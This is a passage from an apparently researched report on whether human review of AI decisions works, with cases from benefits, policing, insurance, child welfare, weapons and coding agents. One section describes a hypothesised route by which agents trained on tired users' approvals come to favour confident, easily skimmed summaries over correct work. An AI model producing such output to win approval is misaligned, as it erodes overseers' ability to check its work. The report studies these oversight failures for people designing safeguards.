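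Some researchers want hospitals to stop treating AI mainly as an assistant. In an editorial described by the North American radiology society (RSNA, 2025), Rajpurkar, who worked on the chest X-ray experiment, and Topol, a physician-scientist, call for clearly separate roles for AI and radiologists. The X-ray experiment supports this view, since its researchers calculated that most cases should go to either the AI alone or a radiologist alone. However, they also found that many more cases would suit a radiologist with AI if radiologists learned to combine the AI's assessment with their own properly, so training could change this conclusion.

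### Cars with and without a driver who supervises

Driving offers a comparison outside offices and hospitals. Driver assistance systems steer and brake by themselves, but a person must watch the road constantly and take over when something goes wrong. In driverless taxis, nobody in the car does this. Watching the road is monitoring rather than decision support, but both rely on a person to catch a machine's errors.

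The evidence for supervised driving systems is disappointing. In 2024, the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a US research group funded by insurers, found little evidence that partial automation prevents more crashes than ordinary safety features such as automatic emergency braking already do. The same year, the US road safety regulator NHTSA finished investigating Tesla's Autopilot and identified at least 13 fatal crashes in which foreseeable driver misuse appeared to play a part. In over half the crashes for which it had enough data, the hazard was visible at least five seconds before the crash, long enough for an attentive driver to react.

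Driverless taxis have done better. In 2025, Kusano and colleagues at Waymo, the largest US operator, analysed 56.7 million miles its cars had driven with nobody at the wheel up to that January. Compared with human drivers in the same cities, the cars had 85% fewer crashes that caused serious injuries and 92% fewer that injured pedestrians. Waymo has an interest in the result, but the effects are too large for a modest bias in the comparison to explain.

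Still, this doesn't show that taking the driver out of a supervised car would make it safer. Waymo's cars have more sensors than most cars with driver assistance, and the company chooses where they drive and can call them back in bad weather. People use driver assistance heavily on motorways, where there are fewer crashes per mile anyway. The studies also use different baselines, since the insurers' group compared cars with and without the feature, while Waymo compared its cars with human drivers. Most importantly, Waymo removed the driver only after its system was good enough to drive without one, and a car that often needs a driver to intervene would be far more dangerous without one.

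The comparison suggests that a supervised system isn't necessarily safer than an unsupervised one, although people often assume the extra safeguard makes it so. A mediocre system with a distracted supervisor can be worse than a much better system with no supervisor.

### When full automation may be safer

The experiments suggest that full automation may be safer when the system alone makes fewer harmful errors than people do with its advice, provided both are tested on the same cases and people have access to everything they can normally find out. This is most likely when the system is clearly better than the people and they have no information it lacks. The earlier error formula also shows that once the system is accurate enough, reviewers introduce more errors than they fix.

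One reply is that averages hide rare but severe errors. Suppose the system occasionally merges two people's records and stops a disabled applicant's payments. If the office tests 2,000 files and finds no such error, the true rate could still be as high as 15 in 10,000 (the upper end of a 95% confidence interval). Driverless cars have the same problem. The US has a little over one road death per 100 million miles driven, so 56.7 million miles are too few to show whether Waymo's cars cause fewer deaths.

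This is a good reason for caution, but it supports human review only if reviewers would notice the severe errors. They may well notice an absurd error, such as a file with two dates of birth, but they are less likely to notice one that looks routine. The office could also vary its use of the system according to how much harm a mistake would do. For example, it could let the system approve clear applications alone but never refuse one, since wrong refusals usually do more harm.

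An AI system can also become less reliable when conditions change. A system that was excellent in March may misread every application after the government redesigns the tax form in April, and its confidence may stay just as high. In December 2025, a power cut in San Francisco knocked out traffic lights, and many Waymo cars stopped at junctions and blocked traffic. Human drivers coped better with the outage. The fault affected many Waymo cars at once because they all ran the same software.

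But people don't always do better in unfamiliar conditions. *Confirmation bias* describes a 2021 study in which people advised by AI did no better than the AI alone on three difficult tasks, even with kinds of cases the AI hadn't trained on. Officials who decide cases without the system's advice may be more useful here, because the office can compare their independent decisions with the system's. If the two sets of decisions suddenly start to differ in April, the office knows that something has gone wrong, even if it doesn't yet know which set is right.

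The remaining argument for decision support is that someone has to answer for the decision, however accurate the AI is. *Beyond autonomy* (2026), which argues that medicine needs AI teammates rather than AI doctors, gives the example of Google's AMIE system, which outperformed primary care doctors in diagnostic conversations but cannot practise medicine. A patient whose treatment goes wrong needs somebody who can explain what happened, put it right and face the consequences if they were negligent.

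But that person doesn't have to decide every case. The head of the benefits department could answer for an automated system by publishing its error rate, compensating people who were wrongly refused, and giving every refused applicant a prompt hearing with an official who can reverse the decision. This would provide weaker accountability than having an official carefully decide each case at the start, but stronger accountability than a routine signature from an official who can't change how the system works.

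## What happens to human review in everyday use?

In some workplaces where an AI system or simpler software was officially only advisory, staff changed almost none of its outputs or signed them too fast to have read the file. In others, staff corrected serious errors. The difference seems to depend on how much time reviewers had, what information they could see, and how difficult or risky it was to disagree. Employers, unlike experimenters, rarely know which outputs were wrong, so most records from these workplaces are better evidence of how people reviewed than of how many errors they missed.

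### Job centres in Poland

From 2014 to 2019, Polish job centres used an algorithm that sorted unemployed people into three groups, called profiles. *Politics and algorithmic articulation of law* (Sztandar-Sztanderska and Mazur, 2025) describes it as a decision support system for caseworkers. A person's profile determined what help they could apply for. About a third of the unemployed got the third profile, which excluded them from most regular programmes.

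Counsellors could change the profile, but they did so in only 0.58% of cases. Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska report this labour ministry figure in *Changing social citizenship through information technology*. Almost half of the counsellors had changed a profile at least once, which shows that many of them knew they could.

Accepting the algorithm's profile took no extra work. To change it, a counsellor had to type a justification, and the software displayed a warning that it recorded all changes. AlgorithmWatch's *Poland* reports that counsellors rarely changed profiles mainly because they were too busy to look closely at each case, but also because they worried about trouble with their supervisors if someone later questioned a decision. Counsellors with that worry probably found it safer to accept a wrong profile than to make a change that could be disputed.

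Counsellors had very little time for review. In 2014, each had an average of 234 unemployed people to look after. The algorithm used 24 questions, and the counsellor had to cover 16 of them in an interview. The average interview in December 2014 lasted 5.2 minutes, and 69% of interviews in 2015 took four minutes or less.

The unemployed could do little to help counsellors find mistakes. The ministry advised counsellors to hide the questionnaire and its answer options from them, because it worried they would game the scoring. Poland's Constitutional Tribunal criticised the lack of legal rules for asking to change a profile. In 2018 it ruled that the government should not have decided by itself what data the tool used, and the government then abolished the system.

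AlgorithmWatch also reports that Poland's state audit office found the profiling ineffective and potentially discriminatory. Counsellors agreed with 99% of the profiles. Given the audit's findings, it seems unlikely that they did so because 99% were right, although nobody appears to have measured the error rate.

*How Context Matters*, a later study of the Polish system, argues that research on oversight has concentrated on people's cognitive limits and neglected their working conditions. It finds that policy, organisation, professionalism and technology all affect how well frontline staff can oversee an algorithm. Training counsellors about automation bias would not have changed their caseload or the warning on the screen.

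The benefits office could avoid a similar incentive by asking officials to write a sentence explaining every refusal, whether or not the system recommended it. This would take time, and some officials would soon paste in the same sentence each time, but agreeing with the system would no longer be the only way to avoid paperwork.

### Police risk scores in Spain

When a woman in Spain reports violence by a partner or former partner, the police use a system called VioGén to assess the risk of another attack. An officer marks 35 risk indicators as present or absent, and the software assigns one of five levels, from "unappreciated" to "extreme". The level determines what protection the police provide. Eticas' *The External Audit of the VioGén System* (2022) explains that officers could raise the level but not lower it.

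In 95% of cases, officers kept the risk level that VioGén assigned. Eticas, an organisation that audits algorithms, didn't have access to VioGén's data and took this figure from a 2014 work by Zurita Bayona. The figure therefore predates the version of the questionnaire that Eticas examined, and officers may have behaved differently since.

The rule against lowering a score prevents officers from wrongly lowering a woman's risk level, which could leave her without protection. But it also means that the officer's main job as a reviewer is to notice scores that are too low. In 2021, 87% of active cases were in the two lowest levels, so most of the missed danger would have been there.

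Raising a score also uses scarce police resources. The developers of an earlier version set the thresholds between levels partly so that the number of women in each level matched the protection the police could provide, so an officer who raised a score was asking for police time they hadn't planned for. Eticas doesn't show that this made officers hesitate, but it cites a 2020 study by Estévez Mendoza in which officers relied on the system more when the pandemic increased their workload.

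The officers' role also affected how much outside scrutiny the system got. A Spanish law requires arrangements for auditing automated government decisions, but only if no human takes part. VioGén fell outside it because officers formally approved each score. Eticas argues that the law should require independent audits for systems like this one, given how rarely officers changed the result.

### The Dutch childcare benefits affair

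Reviewers can also fail because they don't know what they are supposed to check. From 2013, the Dutch tax authority used a model to score applications for childcare benefits, and officials reviewed those with the highest risk scores. In *Xenophobic Machines* (2021), Amnesty International reports that these officials received no information about why the system had given an application a high score.

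An official reviewing a flagged file can search all of it for something suspicious but can't test the system's reasoning. The label "high risk" may also make a missing signature look like attempted fraud. The Dutch tax authority wrongly treated thousands of families as fraudsters and demanded large repayments from many of them. The government resigned over the affair in January 2021.

Better review of the scores would have prevented only part of the harm. Under the authority's strict rules, a small mistake could force parents to repay a whole year's benefit, and an official who corrected a score would still have had to apply those rules. The authority's investigators also pursued families whom the model hadn't selected.

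### Insurance denials signed in batches

In many US states, a doctor employed by a health insurer must review a claim before the insurer rejects it on medical grounds. In 2023, ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported that Cigna, one of the country's largest insurers, used a program called PxDx to compare each patient's diagnosis with a list of the tests and procedures the company accepted for it. If a claim didn't match the list, the program sent it to a doctor for denial. Former employees said the doctors signed these denials in batches without opening the patients' files.

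Internal records showed that Cigna's doctors denied more than 300,000 claims this way in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. That adds up to about 100 hours of work, compared with 50,000 hours if they had spent ten minutes on each claim. One doctor rejected 121,000 claims in those two months. Cigna also sent its doctors a monthly scorecard of how many PxDx cases they had handled.

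Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete" and denied that its doctors could reject claims without examining them. It said the system existed to speed up payment for certain routine screenings. The records are strong evidence that the doctors did not review individual cases, since nobody can read a medical file in 1.2 seconds, but they don't show how many of the denials were wrong.

The cost of human review had protected patients at Cigna. Processing a denial properly could cost a few hundred dollars, so the company had found it cheaper to pay many small claims without checking them. Batch signing made it worthwhile to reject those claims. In 2014, Cigna estimated that adding one nerve test to the PxDx list would lead it to turn down 17,800 claims a year and save $2.4 million.

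Appeals were a weak safeguard. Cigna expected only 5% of patients to appeal a PxDx denial. Nick van Terheyden, a doctor whose $350 blood test Cigna refused to cover, appealed and lost. Seven months after the test, an outside reviewer found that it had been necessary. An office that estimates its errors from successful appeals will miss the wrongly denied people who gave up earlier.

Patients have sued Cigna over PxDx, but the courts haven't yet decided whether the company broke the law. Bloomberg Government's *Cigna Automated Claims Denial Lawsuit Gets Court’s Go-Ahead* (2025) reports that a federal judge let part of one case continue. The judge dismissed the claims for denied benefits but allowed the patients to amend them. According to a joint filing in *Kisting Leung et al v. Cigna Corp* (2026), the two sides were still exchanging evidence, and Cigna had produced nearly 2.1 million pages.

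A dispute over UnitedHealth, another large insurer, shows how hard it is for outsiders to establish what reviewers did. Its subsidiary naviHealth uses an algorithm, nH Predict, to estimate how long patients will need care after leaving hospital. Medicare, the US public health insurance programme for older people, pays private insurers to run some of its plans. In a letter to UnitedHealthcare, US senator Blumenthal (2025) notes that Medicare's regulator says these plans may use software to "assist" their decisions.

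Ross and Herman, reporters for the health news site STAT, obtained the records of a patient called Walter. Two days before payment for Walter's care was denied, a naviHealth medical director cited the algorithm's estimate of 16.6 days in arguing that Walter no longer qualified. This shows that the estimate was part of the doctor's reasoning, but the doctor may also have examined other evidence.

Healthcare Dive describes a lawsuit alleging that UnitedHealthcare pressed staff to use the nH Predict algorithm and deny payment for care that ran past the predicted date. UnitedHealth says it doesn't use nH Predict to decide coverage. The company's documents may show whether it does. A court has ordered it to hand some of them over, according to Health Law Weekly's *U.S. Court in Minnesota Says UnitedHealth Must Produce AI Details* (2026).

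Denial rates are limited evidence of how much human reviewers rely on an algorithm. The Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee (2026) cites federal inspectors' data on nursing home residents who needed a stay in a skilled nursing facility. NaviHealth's denial rate for these residents was nearly 50% higher than that of other insurers running Medicare plans. The difference is a good reason to investigate, but the company's coverage rules could produce it even if reviewers ignored the algorithm.

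### Child welfare workers who corrected the score

In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, hotline workers decide which reports of child abuse or neglect to investigate. In August 2016, the county gave them a tool that scored most reports from 1 to 20, based on the risk that a child would later be removed from home or reported again. If the score for risk of removal reached 18, the tool labelled an investigation "mandatory". Workers could still decide against investigating, but only with a supervisor's approval.

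The county later discovered that the tool had been misreading some of its data, for example by returning zeros where the records contained other values. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, recalculated the scores and compared them with the ones the workers had seen. The fault served as an accidental test because the researchers knew which scores were wrong, although most were only slightly off.

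Workers investigated 66% of all reports labelled mandatory and 57% of those labelled mandatory by mistake, a fairly small difference. They were much better at dealing with scores that were too low, which could leave a child in danger. Among reports with a displayed score between 11 and 15, they investigated almost 60% of those that should have scored higher and only about 30% of the rest.

When investigators visited the families with underestimated scores in that range, they opened a case for more than half of them, compared with 15% of the others, so the workers weren't just being cautious.

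They also took the tool into account. Before it was introduced, they investigated 58% of the reports that would have deserved the mandatory label; afterwards, they investigated 71%. The overall share of reports they investigated stayed at about 45%, so they had shifted their attention towards cases the model rated as riskier.

However, a "wrong" score in this study is one that differs from what the model would have produced with correct data. Even a score based on correct data could have been wrong about a child, so the study doesn't show what share of all the tool's errors the workers caught.

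De-Arteaga and colleagues think that access to the original information was a key reason for the result. Workers knew what the caller had said and could look up the family's history in the county's records, which were correct even where the tool had misread them. They also had experience making these decisions without a score. By contrast, Cigna's doctors reportedly never opened the file, and the Polish counsellors had a few minutes to fill in a form.

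The Allegheny tool didn't explain its scores. If it had displayed the facts behind them, workers might have spotted the fault sooner, or they might have trusted the display and stopped checking the records. For the benefits office, making the payslips easy for officials to open may matter more than having the system describe them well.

The workers needed a supervisor's approval to disagree, but they still declined to investigate a third of the reports labelled mandatory. Requiring approval or reasons for an override may therefore do less harm when staff have time to examine the case and managers expect some disagreement. This is only a guess, because the Polish and American agencies differed in many other ways.

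More recently, in a randomised trial at another US child protection agency, Grimon and Mills (2025, *Better Together?*) let teams of social workers consult a similar risk score for some reported families and not for others. The teams had full discretion and consulted the score in at least 73% of the decisions where it was available. Children in the group with the score had 21% fewer hospital admissions for injuries, although the teams investigated about the same share of families in both groups.

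The teams didn't simply send investigators to the families with the highest scores. Notes from their discussions suggest that the score drew their attention to other information, such as a recent change in a family's circumstances. The benefits were greatest in complicated cases and cases where the teams had expressed doubt.

Grimon and Mills estimate that the teams did better with the score than the algorithm would have done alone. This contrasts with the average result of the experiments in the previous section, but the trial didn't test the algorithm alone, which would have been illegal and impractical. The social workers also had information that the algorithm didn't, including what the caller was worried about.

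These teams had only minutes to decide each case, so a short review isn't necessarily useless. But about five people shared the work, with one looking up records while another took notes, and an official working alone can do far less in the same time.

### What an override rate can show

It is tempting to treat Poland's 0.58% as proof that counsellors were rubber-stamping. But a careful reviewer also rarely overrides a very accurate system. Reviewers change a share *d* of the wrong outputs and a share *f* of the correct ones, so:

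override rate = *pd* + (1 − *p*)*f*

Very different combinations give the same result. The examples below are invented, but all of them match the Polish rate:

| System's error rate (*p*) | Detection rate (*d*) | Wrong-override rate (*f*) | Override rate | Final errors per 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 96% | 0.1% | 0.58% | 12 |
| 5% | 10% | 0.08% | 0.58% | 458 |
| 20% | 2.9% | 0% | 0.58% | 1,942 |

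A manager who saw only the override rate couldn't tell whether the office had the excellent reviewers in the first row or the nearly useless ones in the last.

The override rate is more informative if the office also knows how often the system is wrong. Reviewers can't have caught more errors than the number of outputs they changed, so the share of errors they caught is at most the override rate divided by the system's error rate. Suppose auditors re-examine a random sample of the benefits files and find that 5% of the system's recommendations were wrong. If officials overrode 0.58% of the recommendations, they caught at most about 12% of the errors. The auditors' estimate has a margin of error, but the true error rate would have to be far below 5% for the officials to have caught most of the errors.

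A high override rate can be equally misleading. If officials override 10% of the recommendations of a system that is wrong in 5% of cases, at least half of their overrides must be mistakes. The Allegheny County results are informative because the researchers compared how workers responded to correct scores with how they responded to incorrect ones.

Override rates also miss some of the influence that staff have. Polish counsellors had to fit people's answers into a fixed list. The list had no option for homelessness, so when a homeless person explained why it was hard to find work, one counsellor chose "too much competition" or "lack of job-search skills", depending on what the underlying problem seemed to be. The algorithm then scored that choice. A counsellor could therefore affect the profile without overriding it, and the ministry's statistics would show full agreement.

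This sort of discretion might correct the system or add new errors. Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska found that counsellors may never have asked some questions because they thought they already knew the answers. In the benefits office, an official who types in an applicant's income could make a similar mistake, and then find that the system's recommendation is consistent with it.

### How review changes over time

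People can gradually stop following a tool. A 2011 Kentucky law required judges to consider a risk score when deciding on bail. *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action* (Stevenson, 2018) found that the law significantly changed how judges set bail but only slightly increased the number of defendants released before trial. These changes faded as judges returned to their old habits.

That could be an improvement if the judges were correcting bad recommendations, but judges can go back to a habit without examining each case. De-Arteaga and colleagues describe other research on Kentucky that found judges overrode recommendations for low-risk and moderate-risk defendants more often when the defendant was Black. The office would have a similar problem if its officials lost interest in the system and went back to judging applicants by their postcodes.

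Reviewers can also come to rely on a system too much. Kasneci and Kasneci (2026), in *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting*, suggest that people trust an AI system a little more after each satisfactory experience with it, whether or not they have evidence that it deserves that trust. Severe failures may be too rare to correct the habit. This is a hypothesis, and the paper presents no new data. The hypothesis fits the report of Spanish police during the pandemic better than it fits the Kentucky judges, who had more independence and long-established ways of deciding.

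Kasneci and Kasneci also warn that an organisation can keep human oversight in name while losing the ability to examine what the system recommends. This can happen without anybody deciding to abolish review. If the benefits office loses five of its twenty officials and keeps the same deadline, the time for each file falls from ten minutes to seven and a half, while the office's policy still requires an official to decide every case.

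Reviewers may also lose the skill they need to notice errors. The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied four Polish centres that introduced AI to highlight possible growths. They compared examinations done without AI in the three months before its introduction with those in the three months after. The share in which doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, fell from 28.4% to 22.4%.

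Inexperience doesn't explain the fall, because each of the 19 doctors had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies. Chance alone is also unlikely to explain it (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points).

But the study can't establish that AI made the doctors worse, because it didn't randomise doctors to use AI or not, and the patients in the two periods may have differed. Critics also pointed out that the number of colonoscopies in the study rose from 795 before AI was introduced to 1,382 afterwards, counting those done with AI. The heavier workload might have led doctors to find fewer adenomas.

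Another figure from the study partly supports the critics. After AI was introduced, doctors using it found adenomas in 25.3% of examinations, also lower than the 28.4% they had achieved without it a few months earlier. Since AI usually increases detection, this suggests something else had changed, such as the patients or the workload. Loss of skill could still account for part of the fall, but three months is a short time for experienced doctors to lose so much skill.

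New staff may be a bigger problem than experienced ones. De-Arteaga and colleagues ask whether hotline workers who started after the tool was introduced would correct it as well as those who had learned the job without it. They can't answer this because their study ends in December 2017, less than a year and a half after the tool arrived. A benefits official hired today might never have to work out an applicant's eligibility from the documents alone, and so might never learn how.

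## How do AI companies use the restriction?

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google use their customer terms to restrict their models to decision support for some decisions about people. If the benefits office built its system on one of these models, it would have to keep a person involved in refusals even where the law allowed full automation. The companies also offer agents, which take many small actions during a task. Anthropic has moved towards automation for its agents by replacing some human approval with automatic checks.

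### Which decisions need a person

The version of Anthropic's *Usage Policy* that took effect on 12 November 2026 has the most detailed rules. It lists eleven high-risk areas, including medicine, law, credit, employment and public benefits. In these areas, a qualified person must "meaningfully review" a recommendation from Anthropic's model, Claude, before a customer acts on it or passes it on as advice to someone who might rely on it. The reviewer needs the authority to change the recommendation, the training or experience to evaluate it, and a licence if the law requires one for the work. The customer must also tell the person affected that AI was involved.

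OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in force since 20 November, prohibit "automation of high-stakes actions in sensitive areas without human review". The twelve areas overlap heavily with Anthropic's but also include critical infrastructure and national security. Google's *Generative AI-Prohibited Use Policy* (2024), last modified on 17 December 2024, is much shorter. It prohibits automated decisions that materially harm people's rights "without human supervision" in high-risk fields, and gives employment, healthcare, finance, law, housing, insurance and social welfare as examples.

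| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the person must do | Review the recommendation before it takes effect | Review; the policy doesn't say when | Supervise |
| Who may do it | Someone qualified, with a licence if the law requires one | Anyone, except that tailored advice needing a licence requires a licensed professional | Anyone |
| Decisions in the person's favour | Some need no review | No general exemption | Outside the rule unless they harm someone's rights |

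The policies' wording could matter a great deal to the benefits office. Suppose the system refuses applicants by itself while a supervisor watches a dashboard and can stop it. This might count as human supervision under Google's policy, but it would break Anthropic's, because nobody reviews a refusal before it takes effect. It is unclear whether OpenAI's policy would allow it.

Anthropic's exemption for favourable decisions could save the office a lot of work. Where the law permits, Claude's recommendation to grant a benefit in full can take effect without review, but a recommendation to reduce the amount or attach conditions can't. If the system recommended full approval for 7,000 of the 10,000 applicants, officials would read only 3,000 files, which at ten minutes each would take 500 hours instead of about 1,670. The exemption is based on the assumption that a wrong approval does the applicant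 little harm. That is usually true, but not if the office later demands the money back, as the Dutch tax authority did from thousands of parents.

In criminal justice, Anthropic doesn't accept decision support as a safeguard. Customers may not use Claude to "make or suggest" decisions about whom to investigate, arrest, prosecute or release, so these uses are prohibited even if a police officer approves each suggestion. OpenAI allows law enforcement uses that it has reviewed and approved, provided people remain responsible for high-stakes decisions.

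Anthropic has also widened its review requirement. The requirement previously applied only when the model's output reached consumers, and exempted dealings between businesses. An employer that used Claude internally to rank job applicants could have argued that it didn't apply. The new version covers anyone who uses Claude to screen or rank candidates. However, Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic bans Claude-built fake sites aimed at gaming AI answers*, points out that automatically generated content for publication, which used to require human review, is no longer on the high-risk list.

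### The customer runs the review

The developer sets the restriction, but the customer chooses the reviewers and decides how much time they get to review each file. Anthropic tells companies that build products on Claude that safety is "a shared responsibility", and recommends having a qualified professional check sensitive content before consumers see it.

The developer therefore rarely sees whether the review works. If the benefits office sends its applications to Claude, Anthropic's monitoring may well detect that someone is using the model to assess benefit claims. But the officials use the office's own software to open the payslips, so Anthropic wouldn't normally see whether they do. An office that gives its officials ten minutes per file and one that gives them an "approve all" button could send Anthropic the same requests.

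This makes enforcement better at catching forbidden requests than at catching poor reviewers. According to Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026), the company banned 1.45 million accounts in the second half of 2025, but the total covers violations of every kind, including use from unsupported countries. The November policy lets Anthropic act when it suspects a violation, whereas the old wording had it act when it learned of one. That could help if a refused applicant complained, since the applicant may know something about the review that Anthropic doesn't. OpenAI also monitors use and can withdraw access, and Google's *Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy* page describes both automated detection and human review.

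None of the three policies requires customers to test how many errors their reviewers catch. Anthropic comes closest by requiring meaningful review by a qualified reviewer, but the radiologists who followed wrong mammogram ratings were also qualified.

The developer benefits from these terms even if the human review is poor. Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Terms Act as Liability Shield for Doling Out Legal Advice* (2025) describes an earlier change to OpenAI's terms as part of an effort to limit the company's liability. Some lawyers thought OpenAI had banned legal advice, but ChatGPT kept drafting contracts for people who asked. Anthropic's policy makes the qualified person responsible for the accuracy of what the customer delivers or decides. This is fair if that person has the time and information to check the work. Otherwise it produces what Elish calls a "moral crumple zone", which protects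 the developer, among others.

### The dispute over autonomous weapons

The best-known dispute over such a limit concerns weapons. In July 2025, Anthropic signed a $200 million contract with the US Department of Defense, which the government now calls the Department of War. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), which summarises the later court opinion, Anthropic had loosened its terms for national security work but still prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. Anthropic's public policy is much stricter and bans even targeting software, but it lets the company agree different limits with government customers.

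Anthropic set the weapons limit mainly because the technology wasn't good enough. Its chief executive, Amodei (2026), wrote in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* that today's leading systems are "simply not reliable enough to power fully autonomous weapons". He added that such weapons couldn't be relied on to show the critical judgement of trained troops, and that the necessary safeguards didn't exist. But he thought fully autonomous weapons might eventually prove critical for national defence, and said Anthropic had offered to work with the department on making them more reliable. The limit therefore addressed a present risk, which better evidence could remove. Amodei objected to mass surveillance for a different reason, which was that he feared what a reliable system could do.

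The weapons limit was also fairly narrow. Amodei defined fully autonomous weapons as those that "take humans out of the loop entirely" when selecting and engaging targets. This definition might not cover a weapon that attacks unless a supervisor vetoes it within 30 seconds, even though that weapon would be at level 6 of the ten-level scale, where nobody has to make a decision before the system acts.

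In January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth directed the department to put "any lawful use" into its AI contracts. The department said it did not want to use AI for weapons that operate without human involvement, but according to The Week's *Judge sides with Anthropic in Pentagon AI fight*, it rejected any limits imposed by a private contractor.

A reasonable argument for this position is that elected governments answer for how they use force, while companies don't. Fortune (2026) reports that Anthropic had built safeguards into its models in addition to the contractual limits, so a commander might worry that a model would refuse a lawful request at a bad moment. But a manufacturer has good reason to refuse to supply a product for a use it considers unsafe, particularly if it knows more than the buyer about how the product fails. Amodei accepted that the department makes military decisions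 and could choose another supplier.

After Anthropic refused the department's terms on 26 February, Hegseth formally determined that Claude was a "supply chain risk", and on 6 March the department ordered the removal of Anthropic's products within 180 days. In court, government lawyers argued that AI models are "so staggeringly enormous and opaque" that the department can't evaluate them as it would hardware, according to NPR's *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'* (2026). If that is true, the department has reason both to distrust its suppliers and not to let such a model choose targets by itself.

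Anthropic sued in two courts because the department had relied on two separate laws, as Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026) explains. In August, a federal judge in San Francisco found one designation unlawful. On 25 September, an appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one. The majority found "ample support" for the department's view that Claude posed a national security risk. Anthropic disagreed and said it was considering further review. The department can keep Claude out of its systems unless further review overturns the ruling.

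The appeals court ruled on the department's power to exclude a supplier, not on whether the limit on weapons was wise. The ruling may still make other suppliers more cautious about proposing such limits. The trade association CCIA objects in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the ruling widens what can count as a supply chain risk and leaves contractors less certain where they stand.

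OpenAI reached an agreement with the department at the end of February. According to OpenAI, the department may not use the company's models to independently direct autonomous weapons where law, regulation or department policy requires human control. Tying the limit to the government's own rules makes it easier for the government to accept. Those rules require "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force but don't always require a person to approve each target, so OpenAI's limit may allow some weapons that Anthropic's didn't. OpenAI said the contract refers to the rules as they stood at signing, so loosening them later wouldn't loosen the contract. OpenAI's November policy also requires all national security customers to preserve human judgment and accountability over high-stakes decisions, including the use of force.

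### When the advice is a list of targets

Neither company's limit on autonomous weapons rules out advice about whom to attack. Amodei says the military already used Claude for intelligence analysis and operational planning. Critics of such limits say a system that recommends targets can carry much of the risk of one that attacks them, if the people who approve its recommendations have little time or no other evidence.

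In April 2024, the journalist Yuval Abraham reported in +972 Magazine that Israeli intelligence had used a system called Lavender to mark people in Gaza as suspected militants. Intelligence officers told Abraham that they often spent about 20 seconds on a person before authorising a strike, mostly to confirm that the target was a man, although they knew that the system was wrong in about 10% of cases. The Israeli military denied using AI to identify militants and said that its information systems were only tools for analysts, who had to examine each target independently.

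If the officers' account is right, a human approved every strike, and Lavender would comply with a ban on fully autonomous weapons. But a check of the target's sex can't reveal that the system has confused a militant with a neighbour of the same name. Reviewers would catch almost none of these errors, much as Cigna's doctors must have caught almost none in the denials they signed in 1.2 seconds.

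The restriction would still have some value. A software fault couldn't launch a hundred strikes before anyone noticed, and an investigator could ask a particular officer why a strike happened. To reduce the number of people wrongly attacked, the military would also need to give officers evidence from outside the system and enough time to use it.

### Agents that ask for permission

The user of an agent makes far smaller decisions, but many more of them. A coding agent such as Anthropic's Claude Code reads files, edits them and runs commands on the user's computer. Before an action that might do damage, it can show a permission prompt, which the user approves or refuses. In principle this is decision support at level 5 of the ten-level scale, since the agent waits for the user's decision.

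Approving every action is hard to sustain because agents take so many. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analysed about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from October 2025 to April 2026. Each user instruction led to about ten actions on average, and sometimes more than 100. A typical session had about four instructions, so a user who approved every action would face roughly 40 decisions. The agent also wrote an average of 2,400 words after each instruction.

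Users mostly decided what to do and left the details to the agent. They made about 70% of the planning decisions, such as which approach to take, but only 20% of the decisions about carrying out the plan, such as which commands to run. These percentages are approximate because an AI classifier sorted the decisions, but they suggest that users who approve a single command are often approving something they didn't choose and might not have thought about.

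Anthropic's 2026 post on Claude Code's "auto mode" reported that users accept 93% of permission prompts. As with the Polish job centres, the rate alone doesn't show whether users are careless, and a refusal may mean only that the user has changed their mind. But Anthropic gave approval fatigue, in which people stop paying attention to what they approve, as a reason to change the design.

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that this problem gets worse with use. An agent's user is trying to finish a task and is also supposed to supervise the agent, which means following its plan, its tools and the possible consequences of each step. People cope by taking shortcuts. Experienced developers, for example, may assume that the agent will follow its stated plan. Mitchell and colleagues conclude that "oversight degrades the overseer", because the more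 work the agent takes over, the less practice its user gets at that work.

They also describe how tired reviewers could make the agent itself worse. Developers may treat approvals as a sign that the agent did well, and train later versions accordingly. If tired users approve confident summaries that are easy to skim, training could favour such summaries over correct work. The next version would then be harder to review, and its users would approve even more. This could happen without any developer intending it. The mechanism is plausible, but the paper is a position paper and doesn't show that it has happened.

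Mitchell and colleagues consider the objection that people will adapt to agents as they adapted to search engines. They reply that someone who uses a search engine only has to judge the results, while someone who uses an agent has to authorise actions as they happen. This seems right for an agent that can delete a database, but it is less convincing for one that edits a draft, because the user can read the result at the end and undo any changes. They also consider the objection that better explanations and logs will solve the problem, and reply that tired people won't read them.

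Mitchell and colleagues mainly suggest that agents ask users for approval less often and more usefully. The organisation can specify what the agent may do without approval, so that users see prompts only for decisions that need judgement. The agent can finish a logical unit of work and present the changes together. For consequential steps, it can offer several options instead of one to accept or reject. They also recommend breaks, rotation between tasks and regular practice without AI. But they admit that users may dislike designs that make them think harder, which gives companies that sell agents an obvious reason to avoid such designs.

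### Replacing prompts with automatic checks

Anthropic has reduced permission prompts in two ways. The first is a sandbox, which confines the agent to certain files and network connections. The agent can work within those limits without asking, because the damage it can do is small. In October 2025, Anthropic reported that sandboxing had cut permission prompts by 84% in its own use. Under the risk standards, sandboxing is a design measure, and it doesn't depend on anyone paying attention.

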